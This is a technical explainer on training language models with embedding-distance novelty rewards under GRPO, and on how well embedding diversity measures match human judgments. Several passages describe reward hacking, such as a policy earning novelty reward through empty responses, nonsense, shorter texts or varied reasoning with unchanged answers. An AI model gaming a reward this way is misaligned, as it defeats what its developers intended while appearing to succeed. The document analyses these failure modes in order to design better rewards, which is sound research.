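# Embedding-distance novelty rewards for language model generations

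## How the reward is computed

An embedding-distance novelty reward trains a language model to write text unlike some other text. A second model, the embedder, maps each response to a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) so that texts with similar meanings should get nearby vectors, and the reward is a distance between such vectors. Researchers have used these rewards to widen the range of attacks in automated safety testing, to keep a reasoning model trying different routes through a mathematics problem, and to stop stories and open-ended answers from all resembling one another. The distance takes little compute and needs no human labels, but it is less certain what it measures, because two vectors can lie far apart when the content differs or when only the wording, length or format does.

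Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, leaves a model giving nearly the same answer again and again, and these rewards are meant to address that problem. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with their own versions before instruction tuning. Each model wrote stories opening with "Once upon a time". Another model then labelled every story for eight attributes, such as its location, its genre and the name of its main character, and the researchers measured how widely the labels spread. Variety rose with model size before instruction tuning and fell with model size after it. Asking the tuned models for several different stories at once raised the variety but did not close the gap with the untuned models. Because the study measured variety with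 labels, its evidence for the problem does not depend on embedding distance being a good measure of variety.

### One training step

Training with embedding-distance novelty rewards usually uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt. In each step, the policy (the language model being trained) writes a group of $G$ responses to a prompt, where $G$ is typically between four and sixteen. An embedding model converts each response to a vector, which is used to calculate the response's distance from the rest of the group or from some other set of texts. A separate check gives each response a quality score. The distance and quality score are combined into one reward per response, and GRPO then makes the responses with higher rewards more likely and the others less likely.

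Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, use a plain version of this as a baseline, which they call Diversified GRPO. The reward of response $i$ is

$$r_i = Q_i \cdot D_i, \qquad Q_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i - T}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $D_i$ is the response's mean distance from its siblings, and $s_i$ is its score from a reward model, a trained model that rates whole responses. $T$ is a threshold, $\tau$ sets how sharply $Q_i$ rises around it, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A response exactly at the threshold has $Q_i = 0.5$. Far below the threshold, $Q_i$ is close to 0, so the reward stays low however large $D_i$ is. Far above it, $Q_i$ is close to 1, so further gains in quality add almost nothing to the reward and distance determines the ranking.

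This is a soft form of quality gate, a rule that rewards novelty only when a response passes a test of quality or correctness. The gate can be strictly pass-or-fail when there is an outcome reward, which checks only whether the final answer is correct.

GRPO does not use $r_i$ as it stands. It subtracts the group's mean reward, $\bar r$, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\operatorname{sd}(r)$:

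$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}$$

A positive value of $A_i$, the advantage, raises the probability of every token (a word or word fragment) in response $i$, and a negative value lowers it. A clipping rule limits these changes. With the settings in *DyJR* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, the update stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 28% and stops lowering it once it has fallen by 20%. All tokens in a response share the same advantage, so if a response earns a high distance because it opens with an unusual greeting, the update makes both the greeting and everything after it more likely.

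Because of the subtraction, when every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing, as Kim and No (2026) explain in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*. With an outcome reward, this happens whenever all the answers are right or all are wrong. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) gives this as a reason to add a diversity term, which restores some difference between the rewards. In such a group, however, the policy learns only from distance, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in it. Four distances of 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31 produce the same advantages as four distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9.

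### From text to vector

An embedder is itself a neural network, usually a small one by current standards, and it stays frozen while the policy trains. Its makers produce it by contrastive training. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, a headline and its article, or a sentence and its paraphrase. They feed the network a batch of these pairs and adjust it so that the vector of each text lies close to its partner's and far from the vectors of the other texts in the batch. For a text $a$ with partner $p$, a common form of the loss is

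$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(a,p)/t}}{\sum_{n} e^{\cos(a,n)/t}}$$

where the sum runs over $p$ and all the other candidates in the batch, and $t$ is a small constant. The loss is low when the partner is by a wide margin the most similar candidate.

The embedding model learns which texts count as close from the pairs its makers collected, without an explicit definition of meaning. The texts it learns to push apart are mostly about different subjects. A novelty reward uses the model for a finer distinction, whether two answers to the same prompt differ, but its training makes any two such answers fairly close, so the distances tend to be small. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 solutions per problem on a set of mathematics problems and found a mean distance of 0.071 between them. Spreading the 20 samples over ten system prompts chosen to make the model behave differently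 raised the mean only to 0.101.

The distance in question is nearly always cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at a right angle and 2 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. Albalak and colleagues cap the distance at 1, so any larger angle counts as a right angle. Others divide the distance by two. This keeps every ranking by distance the same but halves the weight of distance relative to any quality term added to it, so a coefficient taken from another study can be off by a factor of two.

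### Four distances and three vectors

Four quantities cover most published rewards. The *group distance* is a response's mean distance from its siblings:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

The *reference distance* is the mean distance from a fixed set $R$, usually answers from the model before training:

$$\mathrm{Ref}(y) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} d(y, r)$$

The *nearest-neighbour distance* looks only at the $k$ closest items, $C_k(y)$, in whatever comparison set is in use. With $k = 1$ it is the distance to the single closest item:

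$$N_k(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c \in C_k(y)} d(y, c)$$

The *marginal contribution* of a response is the change in a set's mean pairwise distance, $\bar D$, when the response joins it:

$$\Delta_i = \bar D(S) - \bar D(S \setminus \{y_i\})$$

Three unit vectors in a plane show how much these can differ. Response A is at 0 degrees, B at 10 and C at 90. A and B are near-duplicates, with a distance of 0.015. The distance is 0.826 from B to C and 1 from A to C.

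| Response | Group distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0°) | 0.508 | 0.015 | −0.213 |
| B (10°) | 0.421 | 0.015 | −0.386 |
| C (90°) | 0.913 | 0.826 | 0.599 |

With group distance, A's reward is about 0.51 because C is far away, even though the group contains a near-copy of A. With nearest-neighbour distance, A's reward is 0.015.

When the reward multiplies quality by distance, the choice between group distance and nearest-neighbour distance can determine whether training makes an unusual answer more or less likely. Suppose A and B have a quality of 0.9 and C, the unusual answer, has 0.4. Quality times group distance gives 0.457 for A, 0.379 for B and 0.365 for C. The mean is 0.400, so only A has a positive advantage and the update makes C less likely. Quality times nearest-neighbour distance gives 0.014 for A and B and 0.331 for C, so only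 C has a positive advantage and the update makes it more likely.

The mean is lenient for a geometric reason. For unit vectors, and without a cap, the mean cosine distance from a set equals one minus the dot product with the set's average vector, so it depends only on that average and not on the number of distinct ideas in the set. In a group of eight responses, with four identical copies at 0 degrees and four at 90, each response has a group distance of 4/7, or 0.571. If all eight responses differ, each at 60 degrees to every other (which is possible in a space of many dimensions), each has a group distance of 0.5. Two ideas repeated four times each therefore score higher than eight separate ideas. Nearest-neighbour distance is 0 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. A determinant reward, based on the volume that the vectors span, also falls to zero when one vector repeats another.

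A drawback of nearest-neighbour distance is that adding items to the comparison set can reduce it but never increase it. A score against ten reference answers is therefore not comparable with a score against a hundred. When the comparison set is a memory, a growing store of the embeddings of earlier outputs, the same text tends to receive a lower reward as training goes on.

Group distance and reference distance also guard against different failures. If the model before training always answered at 0 degrees and the trained policy always answers at 90, every response has a reference distance of 1 but a group distance of 0, because the responses differ from the old model's but not from each other. Albalak and colleagues reward both distances for this reason. In their main method, the policy writes a primer, a short piece of guidance, and a second, frozen model writes the responses. The reward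 for a primer is the product of six factors, five of which contain an embedding distance. These five distances measure how much the responses differ from those of a reference model, from each other and from the responses that other primers produce, and how much the primers differ within a prompt and between prompts. Since the factors are multiplied, a primer that scores very low on one of them gets a low reward even if it scores well on the rest.

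*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses marginal contribution to train an agent that rewrites worked solutions to mathematics problems, so that fine-tuning on the rewrites does less damage to a model's other abilities. The agent produces several rewrites of each solution. A rule checks the final answer, and a language model then judges the reasoning if the answer is correct. A rewrite that fails either check gets zero reward and is excluded from the comparison set, so it cannot make the others look more novel. A rewrite that passes receives 1, plus a weighted term for how readily the original model would produce the text, plus a weighted diversity term. The diversity term is $\Delta_i$, computed with halved cosine distances and set to zero if negative. In the three-vector example, it would be 0.299 for C and zero for A and B.

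A little algebra shows what this does. With $m \geq 3$ valid rewrites,

$$\Delta_i = \frac{2}{m-2}\left(D_i - \bar D(S)\right)$$

so the marginal contribution is the group distance measured from the set's average and rescaled. It ranks responses in the same order as group distance does, and the difference lies in the cut at zero, which removes all payment from A and B. The scale also depends on how many rewrites pass the gate. The same margin above the average earns six times as much with three valid rewrites as with eight. With exactly two, each earns their whole mutual distance, and with fewer than two Wang and colleagues set the term to zero.

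### What the group average does to a distance bonus

Subtracting the group mean is harmless when the reward of a response depends on that response alone. A group distance breaks this condition. If the policy replaces one response with a more distant one, the siblings' distances rise too, since distance runs both ways, and this lifts the very average that GRPO subtracts. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, proved that the expected update therefore counts a response's effect on its siblings with the wrong sign, at a weight of $-1/(G-1)$. For a distance bonus added to a quality score, the share of the bonus that survives, relative to an update that maximizes the group's average reward, is

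$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

That fraction is one third with groups of four and three sevenths with groups of eight, and it never reaches one half. With groups of two it is zero, because both responses receive the same distance, which cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying quality by distance avoids the exact cancellation but does not solve the problem. For two responses the difference in reward is $(Q_1 - Q_2)\,d$, so the better response gets the higher reward at any distance, and a larger distance only increases the difference.

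How much this matters depends heavily on group size. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on questions with four lettered options and a bonus for differing from siblings. With groups of two, GRPO ended with all probability on the single best option at every bonus size they tried. Larger groups do far better with a tuned coefficient. In calculations with graded quality and embedding distances, the best coefficient for GRPO recovered on average 11% of the optimum with groups of two, 89% with four and 96% with eight. For a purely additive bonus, the exact correction is to multiply the coefficient by 3 for groups of four and by 7/3 for groups of eight. When the reward is quality times distance, no coefficient fully corrects the update at any group size.

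Their own remedy, Team-GRPO, credits each response with what it adds to the group:

$$A_i = G\left[\bar r(\text{group}) - \bar r(\text{group without } i)\right]$$

When the reward is group distance alone, this is $G$ times the marginal contribution defined above. For pairwise distances it takes almost no extra computation, since the distances have already been calculated. In a group of two, removing one response leaves a single text with nothing to compare it to, so the method substitutes an estimate from the rest of the batch. On NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts with many acceptable answers, Gao and colleagues trained with a quality-times-diversity reward and found that plain GRPO collapsed in every run. Team-GRPO kept the model's responses varied and beat GRPO on their measure of a whole set's usefulness by 1.16 with groups of two and 0.56 with groups of eight.

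### Published choices

Few of these decisions are standardized. *SD-E²* (Mishra, Lukas and Lahlou, 2026) has the policy write several solution strategies in one response and compares those strategies, rather than comparing separate responses. A strategy counts as distinct if its cosine similarity to each one already counted is at most 0.80. The reward multiplies the number of distinct strategies by the average distance between them. The policy receives this product, up to a cap, only while no strategy has reached the correct answer; after that, it receives a flat bonus instead. The embedder is small (about 22 million parameters), and scoring novelty this way added about 12% to training time compared with a version that only counted strategies.

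Kim and No use embeddings only to check how varied a group of solutions is, and Chen and colleagues use them only to check how varied the output of their system prompts is. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) measured how alike people's stories and product pitches became when they wrote with an AI assistant. Jo and Raghavan found no agreed embedder for this, so they fixed a set of seven in advance, some built to capture style more than content.

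| Work | Embedder | Distance | Compared with | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 1 − mean cosine, kept within 0 to 1, times the count of distinct strategies | other strategies in the same response | training |
| Albalak and colleagues | generic function φ in the formula | 1 − cosine, capped at 1 | siblings; reference responses | training |
| Wang and colleagues | generic function f in the formula | (1 − cosine) / 2 | other valid rewrites of the same solution | training |
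| Kim and No | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 1 − cosine, mean over pairs | siblings, each without its first token | evaluation |
| Chen and colleagues | bge-m3; checks with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and all-mpnet-base-v2 | 1 − cosine, mean over pairs or nearest neighbour | siblings; base model's responses | evaluation |
| Jo and Raghavan | seven, including all-MiniLM-L12-v2, all-mpnet-base-v2, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and embeddinggemma-300m | cosine similarity, mean over the others | texts by other participants in the same condition | evaluation |

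The last column matters because a measure that works on text nobody optimized for it can fail once a policy trains against it for thousands of steps. The policy may raise the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, which is called reward hacking. For this reason, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) keeps lexical and semantic diversity measures out of its GRPO reward and uses them only for evaluation.

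### Settings that change the score

Several seemingly minor choices change the reward, and some create loopholes. One is which text to embed. Chen and colleagues embed the response without the prompt. Including the prompt would add identical words to every text in the group and bring their vectors closer together. With a long prompt and short responses, there would be very little distance left to reward.

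Many current models write a long section of hidden reasoning before the answer, which raises a similar question of whether to embed it. If the reasoning is included, it dominates the vector, and a policy can earn novelty reward by varying its reasoning while the answer stays the same. If the reasoning is removed, identical answers reached by different methods have a distance of zero. The right choice depends on the purpose of the reward. Mishra and colleagues want different methods, so they embed the reasoning of each strategy and leave out its result. Kim and No remove only the opening word, such as "First" or "Let", because they had varied it on purpose and wanted to know whether the rest of the solution changed with it.

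An embedding model's length limit is easy to miss. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, bge-m3 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B accept up to 8,192 tokens and all-mpnet-base-v2 accepts 384, and all three truncate anything longer. With a 384-token limit, two stories that share their first 384 tokens have a distance of zero even if their endings differ, so a reward based on that distance would reward only new openings. Shorter texts are less affected. In three training runs for which Kim and No report lengths, mathematics solutions averaged between 236 and 366 tokens, which roughly fits within the limit, although training allowed responses of up to 8,192. Very short texts are a problem too, because the embedding of a fragment may be unstable or biased. Jo and Raghavan, who tracked drafts as people wrote them, therefore excluded stories under 200 words and pitches under 75.

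Chen and colleagues set the nearest-neighbour distance of an empty response to zero, but for the mean pairwise distance they use whatever vector the embedder returns for an empty string. This is harmless when evaluating models that seldom return empty responses. In training without a quality gate, it could reward a policy for returning them, because the vector of an empty string may well be far from that of any real answer.

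Mishra and colleagues skip strategies with no reasoning text, set the average distance to 0 if none remain, and set it to 1 if exactly one remains. A single strategy therefore scores 1 × 1 = 1, while two strategies with a similarity of 0.7, which count as distinct, score 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. By itself, this rule favours writing one strategy over writing these two. The trained model nonetheless wrote 9.78 strategies per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, probably because another part of the reward increases with the number of strategies and each further attempt is another chance at the bonus for a correct one.

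The choice of embedder made little difference in the one careful comparison among these studies. Chen and colleagues scored the same 58,090 responses with three embedders and averaged the scores for each of 60 combinations of model, dataset and sampling method. Between embedders, these averages correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 for nearest-neighbour distance from the base model's responses and at 0.87 to 0.98 for mean pairwise distance. The correlations for individual responses and sets were 0.85 to 0.94. However, no policy had trained against any of the three embedders, so the comparison doesn't show whether an embedder used in the reward would still agree with one that wasn't after such training.

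## Do embedding distances agree with human judgments of variety?

Several embedders can agree with one another and still all miss what a reader would call variety. Checking them against human ratings is hard because those ratings may be unreliable too. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) therefore collected sets of texts whose variety they had controlled in advance, then tested whether automatic metrics and human raters could recover it. They also distinguished content diversity (variety in what a writer says) from form diversity (variety in how the writer says it).

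### The content test

In the main experiment, crowdworkers continued a short opening: the first four sentences of a story, a Reddit comment, or the first three words of a line from a film. Each worker wrote five continuations that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then picked one and rephrased it five times, keeping its content. For the comment "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one varied set includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a rephrased set includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Tevet and Berant collected 100 sets of each kind for each type of opening. A measure of content diversity should score the varied sets higher, although the wording varies in both kinds.

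The candidates included distinct-n, which is the share of word sequences in a set that are unique, and the mean cosine distance between all pairs of embeddings. This mean distance is the average of the group distances in the set, so it is close to what many novelty rewards compute. The embeddings came from Sentence-BERT, a 2019 model. Ten other crowdworkers also rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5. The table gives the best accuracy that a single cut-off on each score can reach (guessing gives 0.5) and, in brackets, the rank correlation between the score and the kind of set.

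| Score | Story endings | Replies to comments | Three-word openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.77 (0.57) | 0.67 (0.34) | 0.68 (0.33) |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.90 (0.77) | 0.79 (0.59) | 0.81 (0.68) |
| Mean human rating | 0.95 (0.85) | 0.81 (0.63) | 0.89 (0.78) |

With two classes of equal size and few tied scores, the correlation cannot rise much above 0.87, so the human result for story endings is close to the maximum. Embedding distance beat word overlap on all three tasks and nearly matched the raters on replies to comments. Distinct-n did badly because it was near its maximum for both kinds of set.

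Part of the embedder's success probably still came from wording. Changing a sentence's content nearly always changes its words, so the varied sets tend to have more varied wording than the rephrased ones. Tevet and Berant removed this difference from a larger collection of 6,000 sets. They sorted the sets by distinct-n, cut the list into groups of 40 and drew equal numbers of varied and rephrased sets from each group. In the 3,000 sets that remained, distinct-n had no relation to the kind of set. The correlation for embedding distance fell from 0.75 to 0.63 on stories, from 0.68 to 0.53 on replies and from 0.80 to 0.73 on three-word openings. On a sample of about 200 of these sets per task, the correlation for human ratings was higher than for embedding distance by roughly 0.1 on each task.

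A second experiment used text from language models and varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely next word. Distinct-n followed temperature more closely than the human ratings did on all three tasks (0.89 against 0.81 on replies, for example), while embedding distance followed it slightly less closely than the ratings did. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes form, and their sample outputs support this. At a low temperature, the model repeatedly ended a story about a neighbour's fire with "It was a fire", and at a high temperature it added garbled sentences more often than new events. Following temperature closely therefore doesn't show that a metric captures content.

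In the same experiment, people also rated the similarity of every pair of replies in a set, and Tevet and Berant averaged those ratings. The averages correlated with temperature at 0.74, compared with 0.81 when people rated the set as a whole, and the pairwise ratings cost three times as much to collect. Averaging over pairs lost information from the human judgments, so some of the shortfall of mean embedding distance may come from the averaging rather than the vectors.

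Quality can also affect how people rate diversity. In Tevet and Berant's pilot with graduate students, raters gave low diversity scores to varied sets of poor-quality responses. Tevet and Berant therefore asked the crowdworkers to rate the quality of one response first and then to ignore quality when rating diversity. Studies that omit this instruction may get ratings that mix quality and diversity.

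### Paraphrases and nonsense

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) repeated the comparison with twelve metrics and more recent generators. In their main task, a model receives a few concepts, such as *walk*, *dog*, *take*, *park* and *couple*, and writes sentences that combine them sensibly. Three language models wrote sets of four sentences. GPT-4o scored each set's diversity from 1 to 5, and a metric counted as correct on a pair of sets when it matched GPT-4o's choice of the more diverse set.

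GPT-4o's labels are a substitute for human ones. On 70 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with individual human annotators 80.6% of the time on average, and the five annotators agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An embedding metric that agrees with GPT-4o 80% of the time is near the point where we can't tell from its labels whether a further gain is real.

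On sets from GPT-4-turbo, mean embedding distance agreed with the labels 76.9% of the time. Self-BLEU, a measure of the word sequences that sentences in a set share, agreed 48.4% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Most of that gap came from sets the researchers had deliberately broken, some with shuffled words and some with grammatical nonsense, on which self-BLEU was right only 27.6% of the time. On the well-formed sets, self-BLEU scored 73.5%, slightly ahead of mean embedding distance at 72.3%. Nearest-neighbour distance, averaged over each set's sentences, scored 80.2% on the same sets. With the other two generators, mean embedding distance beat self-BLEU on well-formed text by 3 and 8 percentage points.

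The most useful result for reward design comes from sets in which paraphrases replaced some of the sentences. The table shows average scores for GPT-4-turbo's sets, with distances multiplied by 100. A′ and A″ are paraphrases of A.

| Set | Mean pairwise distance | Mean nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 26.8 | 20.1 |
| A, A′, B, C | 22.0 | 12.4 |
| A, A′, B, B′ | 20.0 | 3.1 |
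| A, A′, A″, B | 17.5 | 9.5 |
| Four sentences with shuffled words | 27.6 | 21.3 |
| Four nonsensical sentences | 42.0 | 35.2 |

When every sentence has a paraphrase in the set, the mean nearest-neighbour distance falls by 85%, but the mean pairwise distance falls by only 25%. The embedder evidently placed the paraphrases close together, but only two of the six pairs are paraphrases, so the pairwise mean would fall by only about a third even if their distances were zero. However, the mean nearest-neighbour distance is three times as high for A, A′, A″, B as for A, A′, B, B′, although each set contains two ideas, because B has no paraphrase in the first set.

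In the last row, nonsensical sentences had a mean distance 57% higher than sensible ones. This does not lower the accuracy figures, because Zhang and colleagues only compared sets of similar quality. A novelty reward has no such restriction, so without a quality gate it would score nonsense higher.

### Twenty-one measures on one benchmark

If the averaging is part of the problem, a different formula applied to the same vectors might do better. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) groups 21 such formulas into four families. Eight combine pairwise distances directly, as the mean does. Six describe the geometry of the cloud of points, such as its volume. Five use the distribution of the points or of their similarities, and two use a graph that links the points.

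The benchmark defines diversity by how its collections are built, without human ratings. It uses three components from the work of Andy Stirling, who studied how to define diversity across several sciences. Variety is the number of categories in a collection, balance is how evenly the items spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are. For each component, the researchers built five collections of 10,000 items, changing that component and holding the other two fixed. They computed the rank correlation between a measure's scores and the correct order of the five collections, and averaged it over five repetitions.

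They did this on two tiers of data, one simulated and one natural. The simulated tier contains only random vectors, arranged in clusters and clusters of clusters, so no embedder can introduce errors. The natural tier contains Wikipedia sentences of 100 to 300 characters, with article topics as categories and broader domains, such as humanities or engineering, as groups of categories. A manual check of 750 sentences found that 17.9% gave no sign of their assigned topic. The share was similar across the levels, so these sentences should add noise to the comparison but not bias it.

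Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice in earlier research, did well on the simulated vectors, though not perfectly. On Wikipedia text, with the small embedder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, its average correlation fell to about half. No measure reached 0.9 on all three components there, but the best one in each family came much closer. Graph Entropy averaged 0.88, Cluster Inertia 0.85, Chamfer distance 0.82 and the Vendi Score 0.77. Newer or more sophisticated measures could also do poorly. For example, the log-determinant, which measures the volume that the vectors span, correlated perfectly with disparity on simulated vectors but only at 0.24 on text.

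The mean distance between pairs responds only weakly to added topics in the variety series, where the number of topics rises from 10 to 50 while the number of domains stays at ten. About 10% of random pairs share a topic at the start, but only 2% do at the end. The other 8% now pair neighbouring topics from one domain, and the remaining 90% cross domains throughout. The added topics therefore raise the mean by only 8% of the difference between same-topic and neighbouring-topic distances, and a small accidental shift in the distances between domains can cancel that increase. Chamfer distance, another name for the mean nearest-neighbour distance, doesn't have this problem because the number of sentences per topic falls from 1,000 to 200, so each sentence's nearest neighbour tends to be farther away.

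Three of the stronger measures need a definition:

- MST Dispersion links all the points into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, called the minimum spanning tree, and reports that length.
- The Vendi Score takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the similarity matrix, scaled to sum to one, and computes $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$. It runs from 1, when all items are identical, to the number of items, when all are at right angles.
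- Graph Entropy divides each item's distances to the others by their sum, takes the entropy of the resulting shares and adds up the entropies of all items.

The two groups of eight responses from the discussion of group distance illustrate these differences. One has four copies each of two unrelated ideas, and the other has eight ideas whose embeddings are at 60 degrees to one another. The third column adds a group of eight near-duplicates, each at a distance of 0.01 from the others.

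| Measure | Two ideas, four copies each | Eight separate ideas | Eight near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.571 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| Chamfer distance | 0 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| MST Dispersion | 1.00 | 3.50 | 0.07 |
| Vendi Score | 2.00 | 4.65 | 1.07 |
| Graph Entropy | 11.09 | 15.57 | 15.57 |

Only the mean ranks two repeated ideas above eight separate ones. Graph Entropy, which scored best overall on the benchmark, gives the near-duplicates its maximum score because it depends on how even the distances are, not how large. This flaw would not show up in the benchmark collections, which always span at least ten topics, but it would be serious if Graph Entropy were used as a reward for a group of eight answers.

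Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. They recommend Chamfer distance or MST Dispersion for variety, Graph Entropy for balance and MST Dispersion for disparity, though they caution that even the best measures of disparity are weak. It is unclear how well this advice applies to rewards, because they didn't test small groups or longer texts, and distinguishing ten topics from fifty in 10,000 sentences is a coarser task than judging whether eight answers to one prompt differ. However, their results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues, who used sets of only four sentences and also found that the mean is not very sensitive to repetition.

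### Changing the embedder

The benchmark's results depend partly on the embedder. When Su and colleagues replaced MiniLM with two much larger models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct, the ranking of the four families stayed the same and disparity remained the hardest component. Most correlations rose with Qwen3, but individual measures changed considerably. With MiniLM, for instance, mean pairwise distance did poorly on both variety and balance. Qwen3 made it fairly good on both, while E5 made it very good on balance but left it poor on variety. Graph Entropy's correlation with disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3, which is why the researchers preferred MST Dispersion for that component. The result of a study that reports one measure with one embedder may therefore depend on that pairing.

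The fourth embedder in the comparison was trained to place texts of similar style close together regardless of subject, and as expected, the measures could not recover the differences in topic with it. This confirms that the choice of embedder determines which kind of variety a distance reflects. For example, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, a software package with 22 measures, compared about 800 essays by people with a similar number by language models on the same prompts. With a semantic embedder, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the machine essays. With the style embedder, it was 0.348 and 0.089. A researcher using only the semantic embedder would therefore miss the large loss of variety that the style embedder shows.

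The first two figures are nearly equal, but they mostly reflect distances between essays on different subjects, because both collections cover the same range of prompts. Such essays are far apart whoever wrote them. The figures don't show whether several machine essays on *one* prompt resemble one another more than the human essays do, which is the comparison a group distance makes.

A better general-purpose embedder is not always enough either. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four embedders on mathematics solutions, and cosine distance did not reliably indicate a different solution approach with any of them.

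### Repetition in the human scores

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, returned to the human ratings from 2020 with a new measure. They used the machine-written sets from the temperature experiment, with ten responses each, and not the sets that crowdworkers had written for the content test. Their method comes from topology, the mathematics of shape. It starts with every response as its own cluster and slowly raises a distance threshold, merging clusters as soon as two of their members lie within it. If the merges happen at distances $d_1, \dots, d_{n-1}$, the score is

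$$\mathrm{PLDiv} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i} d_i^2$$

The merge distances are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, so this basic version of the score is similar to MST Dispersion but gives long edges extra weight. An exact copy merges at distance zero and adds nothing to the score.

The score followed the human ratings well on replies and three-word openings but fell behind other measures on story endings. Ba and colleagues attributed the weaker result to repetition. In the story task, 118 of 203 sets contained at least one exact duplicate, compared with 53 for replies and 35 for three-word openings. The number of unique responses in a set, which can be counted without an embedder, correlated with the human rating at 0.82 for stories.

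Ba and colleagues then kept only the 85 story sets with ten different endings. On these, PLDiv had the highest correlation with the human ratings for all five embedders they tried, between 0.55 and 0.63. But it led the Vendi Score by at most 0.033, and with 85 sets a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.72. They also added this analysis after seeing the first result. It shows more clearly how much agreement remains without exact copies. Even the best combination of measure and embedder accounts for about 39% of the variation in human ratings. Larger embedders helped little. The correlation was 0.59 with the Sentence-BERT model that Tevet and Berant had used, and 0.61 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Ba and colleagues did not test mean pairwise distance.

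Two further experiments tested whether the measures detect a controlled loss of variety. In the first, the researchers replaced up to three quarters of 400 instructions with "near-duplicates", which were close neighbours of the instructions that remained, and PLDiv fell by about 20%. This is weak evidence that PLDiv tracks variety in meaning, because the same embedder selected the neighbours and supplied the vectors for the score. The near-duplicates also averaged a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to their originals, so many were probably related instructions rather than duplicates.

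The second experiment is more informative. It used 90 problems, nearly all from mathematics olympiads, with two correct solutions each. GPT-5.6 rewrote the steps of the second solution as paraphrases of steps in the first, until the two solutions differed only in wording. The researchers embedded each step separately and linked the steps into a graph, with both solutions running from the same question to the same answer. The Vendi Score fell by 4.2% and the basic version of PLDiv by 9.0%. Another version of PLDiv, which measures the loop that two different routes form between question and answer, fell by 59.5%. Most measures moved in the right direction, but a reward that changes by only 4% when a second method disappears does little to train a policy to keep that method. The loop version requires solutions to be split into aligned steps, which an ordinary novelty reward doesn't do.

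### From fixed text to a reward

The best argument for embedding distance is that its usual competitor, word overlap, detects differences in content less well. Word overlap was worse in every task of the content test and, on the whole, in commonsense generation. Chen and colleagues found similar evidence in longer creative texts when they compared embedding distances with a language-model judge's scores in their tests of system prompts. For novelty, the two measures' averages for the same 60 combinations as before correlated at 0.91. Word-overlap metrics approached their ceiling once the judge gave a 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising up to the top score. This is an advantage in a reward, because a score near its ceiling cannot separate a fairly varied set from a very varied one.

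Those correlations describe averages over many outputs, but training rewards individual outputs, where Chen and colleagues found weaker agreement. Averaging reduces random error in an evaluation, but within a single group of eight responses, that error can determine which response training makes more likely.

Embedding distances may also agree less with human judgments for stories. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, people rated sets of five stories from three trained models on 30 prompts. Their ranking of the models matched the study's purpose-built diversity reward better than it matched cosine distance. Three models is a small sample, though, and story quality may have influenced the ratings. The study's own model, DivLM, beat a rival model, DDPO, by 31% on diversity in the human ratings but by only 10.5% on the automatic measure. The researchers suspect that people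 gave DDPO's sets lower diversity ratings because the writing was weak.

None of these tests trained a policy against the embedder, so, like the earlier comparison of embedders, they don't show whether the agreement survives optimization. An embedder with a correlation of 0.7 on ordinary text can still misjudge many responses, and the correlation doesn't predict how often such responses will occur once a policy has begun to exploit these errors.

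## What moves an embedding besides meaning

Random errors in an embedder mostly add noise to training, but a policy can learn to exploit systematic errors. For example, if short texts reliably lie farther apart than long ones, a policy can raise its reward by writing less. Researchers have found several such errors by editing texts in controlled ways and measuring how far the vectors move. Most of them were studying search, similarity checks or online discussion, so their results suggest but don't show how a policy trained on a novelty reward would behave.

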